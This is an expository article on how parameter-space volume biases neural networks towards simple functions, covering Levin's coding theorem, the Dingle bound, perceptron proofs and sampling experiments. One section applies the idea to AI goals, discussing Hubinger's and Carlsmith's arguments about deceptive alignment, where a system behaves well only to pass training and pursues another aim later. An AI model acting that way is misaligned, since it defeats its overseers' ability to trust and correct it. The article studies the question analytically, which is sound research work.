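# Parameter-space volume and the functions and goals that neural network training selects

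## Networks, functions and volume in parameter space

A neural network's parameters, a long list of adjustable numbers, determine which function it computes from inputs to outputs. Many different parameter settings can give the same function. A function's volume is the probability that a network computes it when the parameters are drawn at random from the distribution used to initialize the network before training. Since 2018, a group of researchers, most of them at Oxford, has argued that volumes differ enormously between functions, that simple functions have large volumes, and that this explains much of why trained networks succeed on data they were not trained on. Writers on AI safety have extended the idea from the functions that networks learn to the goals that AI systems end up with.

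### Training, and why it ought to fail

A network that sorts photographs into ten classes, for example, multiplies the pixel values by parameters called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear operation and passes the output to the next layer, until the last layer gives an answer. The training set is the photographs with their correct labels, and the loss is a number that measures how far the network's answers on the training set are from those labels. The parameters start at random values. Gradient descent then repeatedly calculates which direction of change in each parameter would reduce the loss, and shifts all the parameters slightly that way. Usually each step uses only a small random batch of examples, which is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. Most modern networks are overparameterised, meaning that they have more parameters than training examples.

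Overparameterisation ought to be a problem according to the classical theory, which *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out for philosophers. The theory concerns the capacity of a class of functions, which is roughly how flexibly the class can fit any labels at all. If capacity is small relative to the amount of data, error on the training set is very probably close to error on new data. This guarantee disappears when capacity is very large, and statisticians have traditionally expected overfitting in that case, where a function matches the training examples but does badly on new data.

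Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that ordinary networks have enough capacity to memorise random labels. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small images in ten classes, and one of their networks had about 1.65 million parameters. Trained on the real labels, it classified every training image correctly and up to 89% of the test images. They then replaced the training labels with random ones and changed nothing else. The network again reached 100% on the training set, but scored 9.78% on the test set, where guessing gives 10%. Fitting the random labels did not take much longer than fitting the real ones. On ImageNet, with about a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.20% of random labels.

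The usual safeguards against overfitting don't seem to explain why networks generalise on the real labels. When Zhang and colleagues switched off two of them, random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights, test accuracy on those labels fell only from 89.05% to 85.75%. SGD also reached functions that memorise the random labels. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that this rules out another explanation, that a network can express memorising functions but SGD effectively searches a smaller class that excludes them.

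The training data alone therefore cannot explain why the network ends up with a good function. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) quantifies this for a two-class version of a handwritten-digit task with 100 test images. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, ways to label those images, and an overparameterised network can produce any of these labellings while fitting the training set perfectly. More than half of the labellings contain between 47 and 53 errors. Fewer than one in 10²⁴ contain three or fewer, yet training routinely finds functions that accurate. Either the optimiser steers towards them, or they were already easy to find.

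### The parameter-function map

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) argued for the second answer in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, and introduced the term "parameter-function map". Let Θ be the set of all parameter settings of a network and F the set of functions it can express. The parameter-function map M takes each setting θ in Θ to the function f_θ in F that the network computes with that setting. SGD changes θ, but generalisation depends only on the resulting function f_θ, so the shape of M matters.

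The volume of a function f is

P(f) = ∫ I(M(θ) = f) p(θ) dθ

where p is the density of the initialisation distribution, typically Gaussian or uniform, and I equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it does not. The integral adds up the probability of every setting that computes f, wherever in Θ the setting lies.

When the inputs are images or other rich data, a tiny change to a parameter nearly always alters the output for some conceivable input, so under a strict definition almost no two networks would compute the same function. Experimenters therefore fix a finite list of inputs and treat two networks as computing the same function when they give the same labels on that list. Mingard and colleagues (2020) used the training inputs plus, in most cases, 100 test inputs.

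A training set S cuts the possibilities down. The posterior over functions is

P_B(f|S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits every example in S, and 0 otherwise

where P(S) is the sum of P(f) over all the functions that fit S. This is Bayes' rule with P(f) as the prior. The functions that contradict the data drop out, and the rest keep their sizes relative to one another. A very crude learning method samples from exactly this distribution: draw parameters at random, test them on S, throw them away if they fail, and go on until a draw fits. The method goes by the name of guess-and-check, and it involves no gradient steps at all.

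Real training has a distribution of its own, the optimiser probability:

P_OPT(f|S) = ∫∫ I(M(θ_end) = f) p_OPT(θ_end | θ_start, S) p(θ_start) dθ_start dθ_end

Here p_OPT is the probability density that the optimiser, started at θ_start and trained on S, finishes at θ_end. Mingard and colleagues estimated the whole expression by training between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment from different random starts, stopping each one as soon as it made no errors on S, and counting how often each function appeared. P_B does not depend on the optimiser. If P_OPT is close to P_B, the bias towards functions that generalise was already present in the map before training began. A large difference would mean that the optimiser adds its own bias.

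### A unit with two inputs

The smallest useful example is a single unit with two weights, w1 and w2. It receives inputs x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if w1·x1 + w2·x2 is above 0 and 0 otherwise. The weights are independent draws from the same Gaussian distribution centred on zero.

On the input (0,0) the sum is 0 whatever the weights, so the output is 0. The output depends on the sign of w1 on (1,0), the sign of w2 on (0,1), and the sign of w1 + w2 on (1,1). Each pair of weights is a point in the plane, and the lines w1 = 0, w2 = 0 and w1 + w2 = 0 cut the plane into six wedges. The weights in each wedge all give the same function, and different wedges give different functions. Because the Gaussian is the same in every direction, the volume of a function is the angle of its wedge divided by 360 degrees.

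| Function | Weights that compute it | Inputs with output 1 | Volume | Posterior after (1,1)→1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 0 | both negative | none | 1/4 | 0 |
| x1 or x2 | both positive | (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| x1 | w1 positive, w2 negative, sum positive | (1,0), (1,1) | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| x2 | w1 negative, w2 positive, sum positive | (0,1), (1,1) | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| x1 and not x2 | w1 positive, w2 negative, sum negative | (1,0) | 1/8 | 0 |
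| x2 and not x1 | w1 negative, w2 positive, sum negative | (0,1) | 1/8 | 0 |

Ten of the sixteen possible functions of two binary inputs have volume zero. Eight of those output 1 on (0,0), which this unit cannot do. The other two are AND, which would require two non-positive weights with a positive sum, and XOR ("one or the other but not both"), which would require two positive weights with a non-positive sum.

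*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) proves that, for a unit of this type with n inputs, the number of input patterns that receive the output 1 is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. With two inputs, the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 each have probability 1/4, which confirms part of the table. The proof fixes the sizes of the weights and varies only their signs. With sizes 3 and 1, for instance, the four equally probable choices of sign give three, two, one and no input patterns with output 1.

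The theorem requires only that the distribution stay the same when a weight changes sign, but the four volumes of 1/8 also require equal variances. If w1 has three times the variance of w2, the volume of "x1" rises to 1/6 and that of "x2" falls to 1/12. A function's volume therefore depends on the network design and the initialisation distribution. However, Valle Pérez and colleagues found that in a small network with two hidden layers, changing the distribution had very little effect on the overall spread of probabilities.

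Suppose the training set contains one example, the input (1,1) with the label 1. Three functions fit it, and together they hold half of the volume, so guess-and-check would need two draws on average. Weighted by volume, "x1 or x2" has probability 1/2, and "x1" and "x2" have 1/4 each, whereas weighting the functions equally would give each 1/3. If we add a second example, (1,0) with the label 1, "x2" no longer fits, which leaves 2/3 for "x1 or x2" and 1/3 for "x1". These two functions disagree only on (0,1), which is not in the training set, so the posterior probability of output 1 on that input is 2/3. Gradient descent on the same unit won't necessarily produce these probabilities.

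### Volume, basin of attraction and local volume

Researchers use "volume" and "basin" for at least three different quantities. Suppose the two-input unit has weights (3, −1) after training, so that it computes "x1".

P(f) does not depend on where training ended. For "x1" under equal variances, it is 1/8 whether or not the unit has been trained.

The basin of attraction is the set of starting weights from which training ends at a given solution. It depends on the training set, the optimiser, the step size and the stopping rule. Changing any of these can move the basin's borders without changing P(f). P_OPT(f|S) measures the basin's size under the distribution of starting weights. With SGD, the basin has no sharp border, because the random choice of batches can lead training from the same starting weights to different solutions.

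Local volume is defined for one particular trained network. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) defines it using an anchor (the trained parameters), a cost function and a threshold. Local volume is the measure of the set of points that can be reached from the anchor along a straight line on which the cost stays below the threshold. The cost may be the loss on a dataset or the divergence between a network's outputs and those of the anchor, and this choice can change the local volume considerably. Around the anchor (3, −1), the weights that still fit the single example (1,1)→1 fill the half-plane where w1 + w2 is positive, which has a measure of 1/2. The weights that preserve the unit's output on all four inputs fill only the wedge for "x1", which has a measure of 1/8.

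In this toy case the second figure equals P(f) only because each function occupies a single wedge. In a network with hidden layers, swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with all their connections, gives the same function at a different point in parameter space. The units in a layer of 1,024 can be ordered in 1,024! ways. P(f) includes all the resulting copies, while local volume covers only the region around one of them, the anchor, and that region also includes networks that behave slightly differently from it.

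Volume also depends on the choice of measure. Each wedge in the example has infinite ordinary area, because doubling both weights leaves the function unchanged. Scherlis and Belrose had the same problem with some real networks. This is one reason they also measure neighbourhoods with the initialisation distribution, under which all volumes are finite. There is little agreement on vocabulary. Scherlis and Belrose reserve "basin" for the region that flows towards a solution during training, while Mingard and colleagues (2020) use "basin volume" for the quantity behind P_B and "basin of attraction" for the one behind P_OPT. Here "volume" on its own means P(f).

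### From volume to goals in four steps

The argument that leads from these definitions to a claim about the goals of AI systems runs as follows.

1. Simple functions have most of the volume.
2. Training finds functions roughly in proportion to their volume, among those that fit the data.
3. So training returns simple functions that fit the data.
4. So, when several goals would fit the training data, training returns the simplest of them.

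No single author is responsible for the whole chain, and each step can fail while the others hold.

The first step requires simple functions to hold most of the volume together, which is a stronger claim than that a typical simple function has more volume than a typical complex one. Complex functions are exponentially more numerous, so the stronger claim requires the volume per function to fall with complexity faster than the number of functions rises. A general mathematical bound limits the volume of complex functions, but it cannot show by itself that a given map is biased at all. Even the weaker claim is only a tendency. In the two-input unit, "x1 or x2" has twice the volume of "x1", although "x1" is the shorter formula.

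The word "simple" also has to mean something other than "probable". Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, uses the term "trivial simplicity" for treating whatever has a high prior probability as simple. That usage makes the first step true by definition. Testing the step requires an independent measure of simplicity, usually Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces an object. No algorithm can compute it in general, so experimenters use stand-ins such as how much a compression method can shorten the function's table of outputs.

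The second step is an assumption, which Valle Pérez and colleagues state informally, that SGD samples the parameter settings with zero training error "close to uniformly". This assumption is central to the volume hypothesis, the claim that training generalises mainly because solutions that generalise well fill most of the parameter space that fits the data. In the strongest version, training samples exactly from the Bayesian posterior, which Scherlis and Belrose think is probably false for real networks. They find it more plausible that volume governs which of the separate low-loss regions training ends in, but not where it ends within a region.

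Direct evidence also shows that the match can break down. When Mingard and colleagues (2020) randomised 20% of the labels in a digit-recognition task, the functions found by both training and an approximation to random sampling made up 99.3% of the posterior but only 24.3% of the training results. Training therefore mostly found functions that random sampling hardly ever produced. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the differences in volume were too small in this case to outweigh the other influences on the optimiser.

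Even if the first two steps are sound, the third can fail, because the data may exclude every simple function. With fully random labels, for example, any function that fits the data is complex, and training still finds one. When training does find a simple function, its simplicity helps on new data only if the pattern behind the data is also simple, as Sterkenburg and colleagues emphasise. Classical theorems connect the low capacity of a whole class of functions with good generalisation, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of an individual function. Explaining generalisation by simplicity therefore requires the assumption that patterns in the world, or at least in the datasets people collect, are simple, and that assumption has to be defended.

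The fourth step comes from the safety literature. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, asks whether training would produce a system that behaves well only to get through training and pursue some other aim later. He describes two views of how training works. Under low path dependence, similar training runs all reach essentially the same solution, the simplest one that fits, and he cites the agreement between SGD and random sampling as support. Under high path dependence, the outcome depends on what a network happens to learn early on. His evidence for this view includes copies of the language model BERT that generalised quite differently after further training on identical data. Hubinger leans slightly towards the first view but considers both plausible.

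Sampling by volume does not support the claim "the simplest one that fits" as worded. A sampler returns the largest function more often than any other, but this may still be in a minority of runs. In the two-input unit with one training example, it returns a different function in half of all runs. The step also moves from functions to goals. A goal here is what a system's behaviour is directed at across situations, including ones absent from its training. If the coin in a video game is always at the right-hand edge of the screen during training, then "get the coin" and "go right" fit the training equally well. Countless functions could count as pursuing either goal, with different degrees of skill and different mistakes, and the goal's volume would be the sum of theirs. The first three steps do not guarantee that the goal with the shortest description has the largest volume.

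Hubinger's own comparison avoids that sum by dividing a system into a world model, a procedure for choosing actions and a goal, and letting only the goal vary. Carlsmith doubts that real systems can be divided so cleanly. For example, a system that behaves well for strategic reasons has to reason about when to do so, and that reasoning may take up additional parameters, which a comparison of goals alone would leave out.

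## Why simple functions should take up more volume

The argument starts with an idea from algorithmic information theory, which studies the shortest programs that produce individual objects. Drawing parameters at random corresponds to typing a program at random. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* illustrates this with monkeys typing into a programming language. They type a given short program far more often than a given long one, so outputs that a short program can produce come up more often.

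Leonid Levin proved an exact version in 1974. Suppose random bits go into a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. A particular program of l bits then has probability 2^(−l). The shortest program for an output x has K(x) bits, so P(x), the probability that the machine produces x, is at least 2^(−K(x)). Levin's coding theorem adds that all the longer programs for x together can raise this by no more than a constant factor:

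2^(−K(x)) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + O(1))

O(1) stands for a term that does not depend on x. Roughly speaking, each extra bit of complexity halves the probability.

Neural networks are not universal Turing machines, but *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* argues by analogy that the same bias should appear if they can roughly imitate one, with parameter settings in the role of programs. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derive a weaker result without the analogy, for ordinary maps from a finite set of inputs to a set of outputs.

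### The bound and its derivation

Their bound, with the constant b written as Valle Pérez and colleagues write it when they apply it to networks, is

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(x) + b)

Here P(x) is the probability that a random input gives the output x, and K̃(x) is a computable stand-in for K(x), usually based on a compression algorithm. The constants a > 0 and b depend on the map but not on x. For a neural network, the inputs of the map are parameter settings and the outputs are functions, so P(x) is the volume of the function x.

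Let M be a map that takes 2^n equally likely inputs to outputs. The derivation runs as follows.

1. A short program that has M and n available can run M on every input and count how often each output appears. This gives P(x) for every x. The program may take impossibly long to finish, but Kolmogorov complexity counts only its length.
2. From these probabilities the program can construct a Shannon–Fano–Elias code, which assigns each output a binary code word of about 1 − log₂ P(x) bits. Common outputs get short words, and no word is the beginning of another.
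3. The program and the code word together identify x. Let K(x|M,n) be the length of the shortest program that produces x when M and n are available. It can't exceed −log₂ P(x) by more than a constant, and therefore P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x|M,n) + O(1)).
4. If M and n take few bits to describe compared with x, having them available saves little, and K(x) can replace K(x|M,n).

For example, a network with seven binary inputs computes functions whose full output tables are 128 bits long. If one of these functions has a volume of one in a million, its code word is about 21 bits long. A function that random parameters produce that often must therefore have regularities that make its table compressible, unless the unknown constant is large.

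The inequality in step 3 is a theorem. Step 4 is exact only in the limit of very complex outputs, and replacing K with a compression measure at the end is an assumption that Dingle and colleagues test on examples. The bound worked well for RNA folding and for models of a biological clock, plant growth and financial trading, even though these systems are too small for the constants to be provably negligible.

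### The conditions, and whether networks meet them

Dingle and colleagues list five conditions for the bound to be useful, and Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that networks meet them.

| Condition | Why networks are said to meet it |
|---|---|
| The map takes far fewer bits to describe than a typical output | One procedure reads the parameters, fills in the network and evaluates it on all inputs. Its description grows like log n for n binary inputs, while a typical function takes 2ⁿ bits |
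| There are many more inputs than outputs | Overparameterised networks have many parameter settings for each function |
| There are many outputs | Seven binary inputs already allow 2¹²⁸ functions |
| The map is nonlinear | The hidden units and the final threshold are nonlinear |
| Few outputs are pseudorandom, meaning simple but random-looking to a compression algorithm | Random sampling has not turned up functions with both high probability and high measured complexity |

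The proof requires a finite set of inputs, whereas parameters are usually treated as continuous. This isn't a serious obstacle, because computers store parameters with finite precision.

The first condition is the most important. Dingle and colleagues built a map that violates it. The map multiplies a string of 32 bits by a fixed 32 × 32 matrix of random entries, each 1 or −1, then replaces each negative result with 0 and every other result with 1. Some outputs were much more probable than others, but the probable ones were not simpler. The matrix has 1,024 random entries and the output only 32 bits, so the details of the map dominate the output. The bias towards simple outputs appeared when they used a matrix whose rows were shifted copies of one very regular row. In a neural network, the random numbers are inputs to the map, not part of its definition, so the random-matrix result is not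 direct evidence against a simplicity bias in networks.

The first condition fails as stated when the inputs are images. The map includes the fixed list of inputs that experimenters use to tell functions apart, and a list of 1,000 photographs takes far more bits to describe than 1,000 labels. Step 3 of the derivation still holds, but K(x|M,n) then measures how briefly one can describe the labels to someone who already has the photographs. That is a reasonable notion of simplicity for a classifier, but it differs from the simplicity of the labels alone.

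### What an upper bound cannot show

The bound would also hold if every function had the same volume, so it cannot show that a map is biased. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that any bias that exists will follow the bound. Unbiased networks may well exist. Mingard and colleagues (2019) discuss other researchers' finding that some settings give a nearly uniform distribution over functions, and attribute it to a "chaotic" regime of large random weights. This regime occurs with some types of hidden unit but probably not with ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) notes that there is still no complete account of which maps favour simple outputs.

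Under the bound, a function with a large volume must be simple, but a simple function may have a small volume or none. For the two-input unit described earlier, "x1 or x2" has a volume of 1/4, while "x1 and x2" has a volume of zero, even though its formula is just as short.

People on AI safety forums have given less artificial examples. Copying a string of bits from input to output takes only a few words to describe, but an ordinary fully connected network has great difficulty learning to do it. If the training set contains only odd numbers, the network does not reliably copy even numbers, because its design has no compact way to express "each output equals the corresponding input". Such networks have similar trouble recognising palindromes. Kolmogorov complexity also does not account for running time, so a short program may repeat a procedure billions of times, whereas a feed-forward network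 performs a fixed number of steps.

There is a partial reply. Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2019), in *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, prove that outputs far below the bound are rare in random draws. Consider all the outputs whose probability is at least Δ bits below the upper limit, that is, smaller than the limit by a factor of 2^Δ or more. Their total probability is at most 2^(−Δ) times the sum of the upper limits. The sum of 2^(−K(x|M,n)) over all outputs can't exceed 1, because no program in this theory is the beginning of another. The far-off outputs therefore have a combined probability of at most

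2^(−Δ + O(1))

With Δ = 10, this is about one draw in a thousand, before accounting for the unknown constant. In the maps they examined, the upper limits typically summed to between 10 and 100, which implies that at least 90% of random draws land within a factor of 100 to 1,000 of the limit. This is close, given that the probabilities vary by dozens of orders of magnitude.

But the result concerns random draws, so it does not guarantee that any particular simple function is probable. Dingle and colleagues (2019) compare two folded shapes of a short RNA molecule that have equal measured complexity, although one is about 560 times as probable as the other. The rarer shape needs several isolated bonds, which RNA does not form easily. They also consider a finite state transducer, a simple machine with a fixed amount of memory that converts one string into another. It very rarely outputs a long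 run of zeros followed by an equally long run of ones, because its memory is too small to count the zeros. So a randomly drawn network will probably compute a function about as probable as its complexity allows, but the objection still applies to any target function that suits the architecture badly.

### The number of functions against the volume of each

Even if every function sat exactly on the bound, simple functions would not necessarily hold most of the volume. About 2^K functions have complexity K, because each extra bit of description doubles the number of possible descriptions. If each has a volume near 2^(−aK + b), their total volume is

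2^K × 2^(−aK + b) = 2^((1−a)K + b)

When a is below 1, the number of functions grows faster with complexity than their individual volumes shrink, so the most complex functions hold most of the volume. When a equals 1, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity has the same total volume. Simple functions hold most of the volume only when a is above 1. The table shows the results for seven binary inputs, with K from 0 to 128.

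| a | Total volume at each level when K rises by 10 | Share held by functions with K of 64 or less |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (all functions equally probable) | grows by a factor of 1,024 | about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 0.9 | doubles | about 1% |
| 1 | stays the same | about 50% |
| 1.1 | halves | about 99% |

At a = 0.9, a function of complexity 64 still has about 10¹⁷ times the volume of one with complexity 128. A plot of volume against complexity would show an enormous bias towards simplicity, but 99% of random draws would give a function from the more complex half of the range.

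What value does a have, then? Dingle and colleagues (2018) estimate it as

a ≈ log₂(N_O) / max K̃

where N_O is the number of possible outputs. This makes the bound equal 1 at zero complexity and fall to the average probability, 1/N_O, at the highest complexity. For a network that can express all 2¹²⁸ functions, with complexity running up to 128, it gives a ≈ 1, exactly the borderline case.

Values of a measured with a compression algorithm need careful interpretation. For RNA molecules of length 55, the estimate is 0.32, which would mean that complex outputs dominate the map if the number of structures grew as 2^K. The number grows much more slowly than that, because there are only about 10¹³ (roughly 2⁴³) structures, spread over a complexity scale that goes up to about 135. Simple outputs dominate only if the volume per output falls faster than the number of outputs rises, with both measured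 on the same scale. The default estimate of a effectively assumes that the two rates are equal, so the theory puts networks near the borderline but cannot predict which side they fall on. Sampling suggests that both cases occur. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) reports that the total volume at each complexity level was nearly constant when a network's initial weights were moderate, and strongly skewed towards complex functions when they were much larger.

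Fortunately for the volume hypothesis, the borderline case may be enough once there are training data. Suppose a = 1, so that each of the 129 levels of complexity has about 2^(−7) of the volume, and suppose that the target function has complexity K_t. If it has a typical volume for its level, that volume is about 2^(−K_t − 7). Mingard and colleagues (2023) approximate the chance that a function with error rate ε fits m training examples as (1 − ε)^m. A function unrelated to the target is wrong half the time, so its chance is 2^(−m). The odds in favour of the target, against all the unrelated functions together, are then roughly

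2^(m − K_t − 7) to 1

With 64 training examples and a target of complexity 30, the odds are about 130 million to 1 in favor of the target. With a target of complexity 100, they are about 2⁴³ to 1 against it. The calculation leaves out functions that differ from the target on only a few inputs, which are much harder for the data to exclude, so it does not imply that a sampler would find the exact target. But it explains why simple functions need not hold most of the volume before training. They need a volume not much below 2^(−K), which the one-sided bound does not guarantee for individual functions.

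*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) treats the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias. If the target function is simple and takes up a comparatively large volume of parameter space, a random guess has a non-negligible chance of hitting it, so guess-and-check can succeed in a few attempts.

### What has been proved for perceptrons and deeper networks

The coding-theorem argument assumes that the bias exists. Mingard and colleagues (2019) prove directly that it exists for a perceptron, a single unit of the kind used in the two-input example. Their perceptron has n binary inputs and no threshold term (a constant added to the weighted sum). The theorem mentioned earlier shows that the number t of input patterns that receive the output 1 takes each value from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 with probability 2⁻ⁿ, because each choice of signs for the weights produces a different t.

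A bias in the volumes of individual functions follows because some values of t allow many more functions than others. If the perceptron can compute |F_t| different functions with t ones in their tables, their average volume is

2^(−n) / |F_t|

Only one function has t = 0. Exactly n functions have t = 1, because if a perceptron outputs 1 for only one pattern, that pattern must contain a single 1. With seven inputs, "always 0" therefore has a volume of 1/128, and functions with t = 1 have an average volume of 1/896. Mingard and colleagues (2019) expect far more functions at intermediate values of t, and hence much smaller volumes.

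The two-input unit agrees with the formula. It has 1, 2, 2 and 1 functions with t = 0, 1, 2 and 3, which gives average volumes of 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 and 1/4. Giving the two weights unequal variances shifts volume between "x1" and "x2", but their average is still 1/8. The theorem fixes the total volume for each t, but how functions with the same t share that total depends on the details of the distribution.

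The theorem is about the balance of zeros and ones, which Mingard and colleagues (2019) measure by entropy. If p is the fraction of inputs with output 1, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A Boolean function's entropy is 0 if the function is constant and 1 if it outputs 0 and 1 equally often. A low-entropy function has a fairly short formula, because the formula can list just the inputs that give the rarer output. This takes fewer than 2n logical connectives per listed input, where n is the number of input bits. However, some functions with short descriptions have high entropy. The function that outputs 1 when an odd number of input bits are 1 has a very short description and the highest possible entropy.

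For deeper networks, they prove three more limited results:

- Extra layers without a nonlinear step leave the distribution of t the same as for the perceptron.
- With ReLU units between the layers, the probability of "always 0" is at least 2^(−n), so it is no smaller than in the perceptron.
- In the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers with Gaussian weights and no threshold terms, adding a ReLU layer never raises the average entropy of the function, and lowers it if any two of the inputs are less than perfectly correlated.

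The third result also holds for networks with threshold terms if those terms vary enough between draws. If they vary less, it holds only if the network is deep enough. For networks of realistic width, the evidence comes from sampling.

The perceptron, which has no hidden layers, can be an exception. If the inputs are −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, a perceptron without a threshold term gives opposite outputs to opposite inputs, so exactly half of its outputs are 1, which is the maximum entropy. When Mingard and colleagues (2019) added layers in experiments, this effect quickly disappeared.

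The bias can also be too strong. As depth increases, the initial probabilities of "always 0" and "always 1" each approach 1/2, which leaves little probability for useful functions. The theorems establish a bias towards lopsided functions, which is one kind of simplicity, but probably not the kind that best explains why networks succeed on balanced image-recognition tasks.

### Which kind of simplicity volume tracks

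In the two-input unit, "x1 or x2" has twice the volume of "x1" despite its longer formula. Entropy does rank "x1 or x2" as simpler, at 0.81 against 1 for "x1", but it also gives 0.81 to "x1 and not x2", which has only half the volume of "x1 or x2". The code from the derivation matches the volumes, with 3 bits for "x1 or x2" and 4 for "x1", but only because the volumes determine the lengths of its codewords.

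A factor of two is one bit, well within the bound's unknown constants, so the example does not refute the bound. It does show that ranking functions by volume does not have to match ranking them by the length of their formulas. The ranking by volume also depends on the network. Adding a threshold term to the unit would give "x1 and x2" a positive volume without shortening its formula.

*Solomonoff induction* (2026) makes a more general criticism. Solomonoff's universal prior is the theoretical ideal that weights each hypothesis by roughly 2^(−K). Valle Pérez and colleagues use compressed length as a proxy for K, which suggests that networks come with something like this prior. *Solomonoff induction* argues that any method of prediction corresponds to some way of measuring description length, and so has some simplicity bias. It concludes that calling one particular bias a proxy for "the" universal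 prior adds nothing useful and may not even be meaningful. This seems right about the label, but the finding is still informative, because volume was related to compressed length in the networks that Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled, and it was not for the outputs of the random matrix.

A comment on the forum post *my criticism of singular learning theory* similarly distinguishes the complexity in that theory from Kolmogorov complexity. Singular learning theory studies the geometry of the parameter settings around a solution, and the complexity in its theorems measures how hard it is to represent something with a given model's parameters. Kolmogorov complexity is supposed to be a property of the object itself. The commenter believes that the two are related but not the same. K(x|M,n) is complexity relative to a map, so it too should not be treated as a property of the object alone.

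More recent work focuses on properties of the network itself. *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries* (2026) analyses Langevin dynamics, a noisy version of gradient descent, and finds a preference for functions that change slowly as the parameters move, along with a bias towards sparsity. Such functions would have large volumes because the parameters can move far with little effect on the function. This does not establish whether they also have short descriptions, which may depend on the architecture.

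Simplicity bias could also come from a preference for small weights. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that choosing the network with the smallest weights is enough to strongly favour algorithmically simple functions. In the two-input unit, this criterion and volume favour different functions. Suppose that the weighted sum must be at least 1 wherever the output is 1, and at most 0 elsewhere. The smallest weights are then (1, 0) for "x1", with length 1, and (1, 1) for "x1 or x2", with length about 1.41. A penalty on large weights would therefore favour "x1", while random sampling favours "x1 or x2".

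## What randomly drawn networks compute

The direct way to measure how biased a given network is toward certain functions is to draw its parameters at random many times and record which function each draw produces, because theory alone is not enough to determine this.

### A network with seven binary inputs

Valle Pérez and colleagues randomly drew a network's parameters up to 10¹⁰ times, from several Gaussian and uniform distributions, and counted how often each function appeared. The network was small enough for the same function to come up repeatedly. It takes seven binary inputs, has two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each, and outputs a single bit. It can express almost all of the 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible functions of those inputs.

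If every function had the same volume, the chance of seeing any function twice in 10¹⁰ draws would be about one in 10¹⁹. In fact, many functions recurred, and some were very common. When ranked from most to least frequent, their frequencies closely followed a Zipf law,

P(r) = 1 / (r ln N_O)

where r is a function's rank and N_O = 2¹²⁸ is the number of possible functions. Since ln N_O is about 88.7, the law gives the commonest function 1.1% of the draws, the tenth 0.11%, and the millionth about one draw in 89 million. The formula has no adjustable parameters, which makes the fit impressive.

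The experiment's observations cover about eight orders of magnitude in P(f). The often-quoted range of 39 orders comes from extending the Zipf law to the last rank, where it gives a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴¹, so the other thirty or so orders are extrapolation. A sample of 10¹⁰ draws cannot measure probabilities below 10⁻¹⁰, and under the fitted law, only the 110 million or so most probable functions are common enough to expect even once. Even the lower end of the observed range is unreliable, because a function that appears once gets an estimated probability of 10⁻¹⁰ even if its true probability is far smaller.

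According to the fitted law, those 110 million functions together hold only about 21% of the volume. The other 79% must belong to functions rarer than one in 10¹⁰, so most draws give a function too rare for this experiment to measure. These rarer functions could share that volume in many ways, so the probability of the rarest function is a guess.

### Frequency against complexity

To compare frequency with simplicity, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function as a string of 128 bits, with the inputs in numerical order, and calculated its Lempel-Ziv complexity. The Lempel-Ziv algorithm reads a string from one end and adds a word to a dictionary whenever it meets a stretch that it hasn't seen before. A repetitive string needs few words. The measure is

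K_LZ = log₂(128) × (words reading forwards + words reading backwards) / 2

except that the two constant strings get the minimum value, log₂(128) = 7. In a sample of 10⁸ draws, all the high-frequency functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, as the bound from algorithmic information theory predicts.

The pattern was similar when complexity was measured instead by the size of the smallest Boolean expression that a standard minimisation method could find, or by how often the output changes when one or two input bits flip. The measures rank some functions differently. For example, the string 101010… has the highest possible entropy but a very low Lempel-Ziv complexity.

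That example matters because the theorem for perceptrons established only a bias towards lopsided functions. Mingard and colleagues (2019) also sampled a seven-input perceptron 10⁸ times. The most frequent function with 64 ones, half of the 128 outputs, appeared more often than the most frequent function with 47. They attribute this to simple patterns such as 0101…, which are possible only with 64 ones. Both functions were considerably rarer than the most frequent functions overall. The perceptron is therefore biased towards regular patterns as well as lopsided functions, but the bias towards lopsided functions is stronger.

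In samples of 10⁶ draws, Valle Pérez and colleagues found complex functions more often with two hidden layers than with none, most likely because a perceptron, which has no hidden layers, can't express many of them. With five and eight hidden layers, the distribution moved back towards simple functions.

They also tried a larger case, a four-layer convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters across the whole image) that labelled 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images. With two classes there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label the images, so it was not feasible to estimate a labelling's probability by counting how often it recurred. Instead, they drew the parameters 250 times and used a Gaussian process to calculate the probability of each resulting labelling. A random network becomes a Gaussian process as its layers become infinitely wide, which means that its outputs on any fixed list of inputs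 follow a joint Gaussian distribution whose correlations depend on the architecture. In a test with ten images of handwritten digits and a fully connected network, where counting was feasible, the Gaussian process matched the counted frequencies very well.

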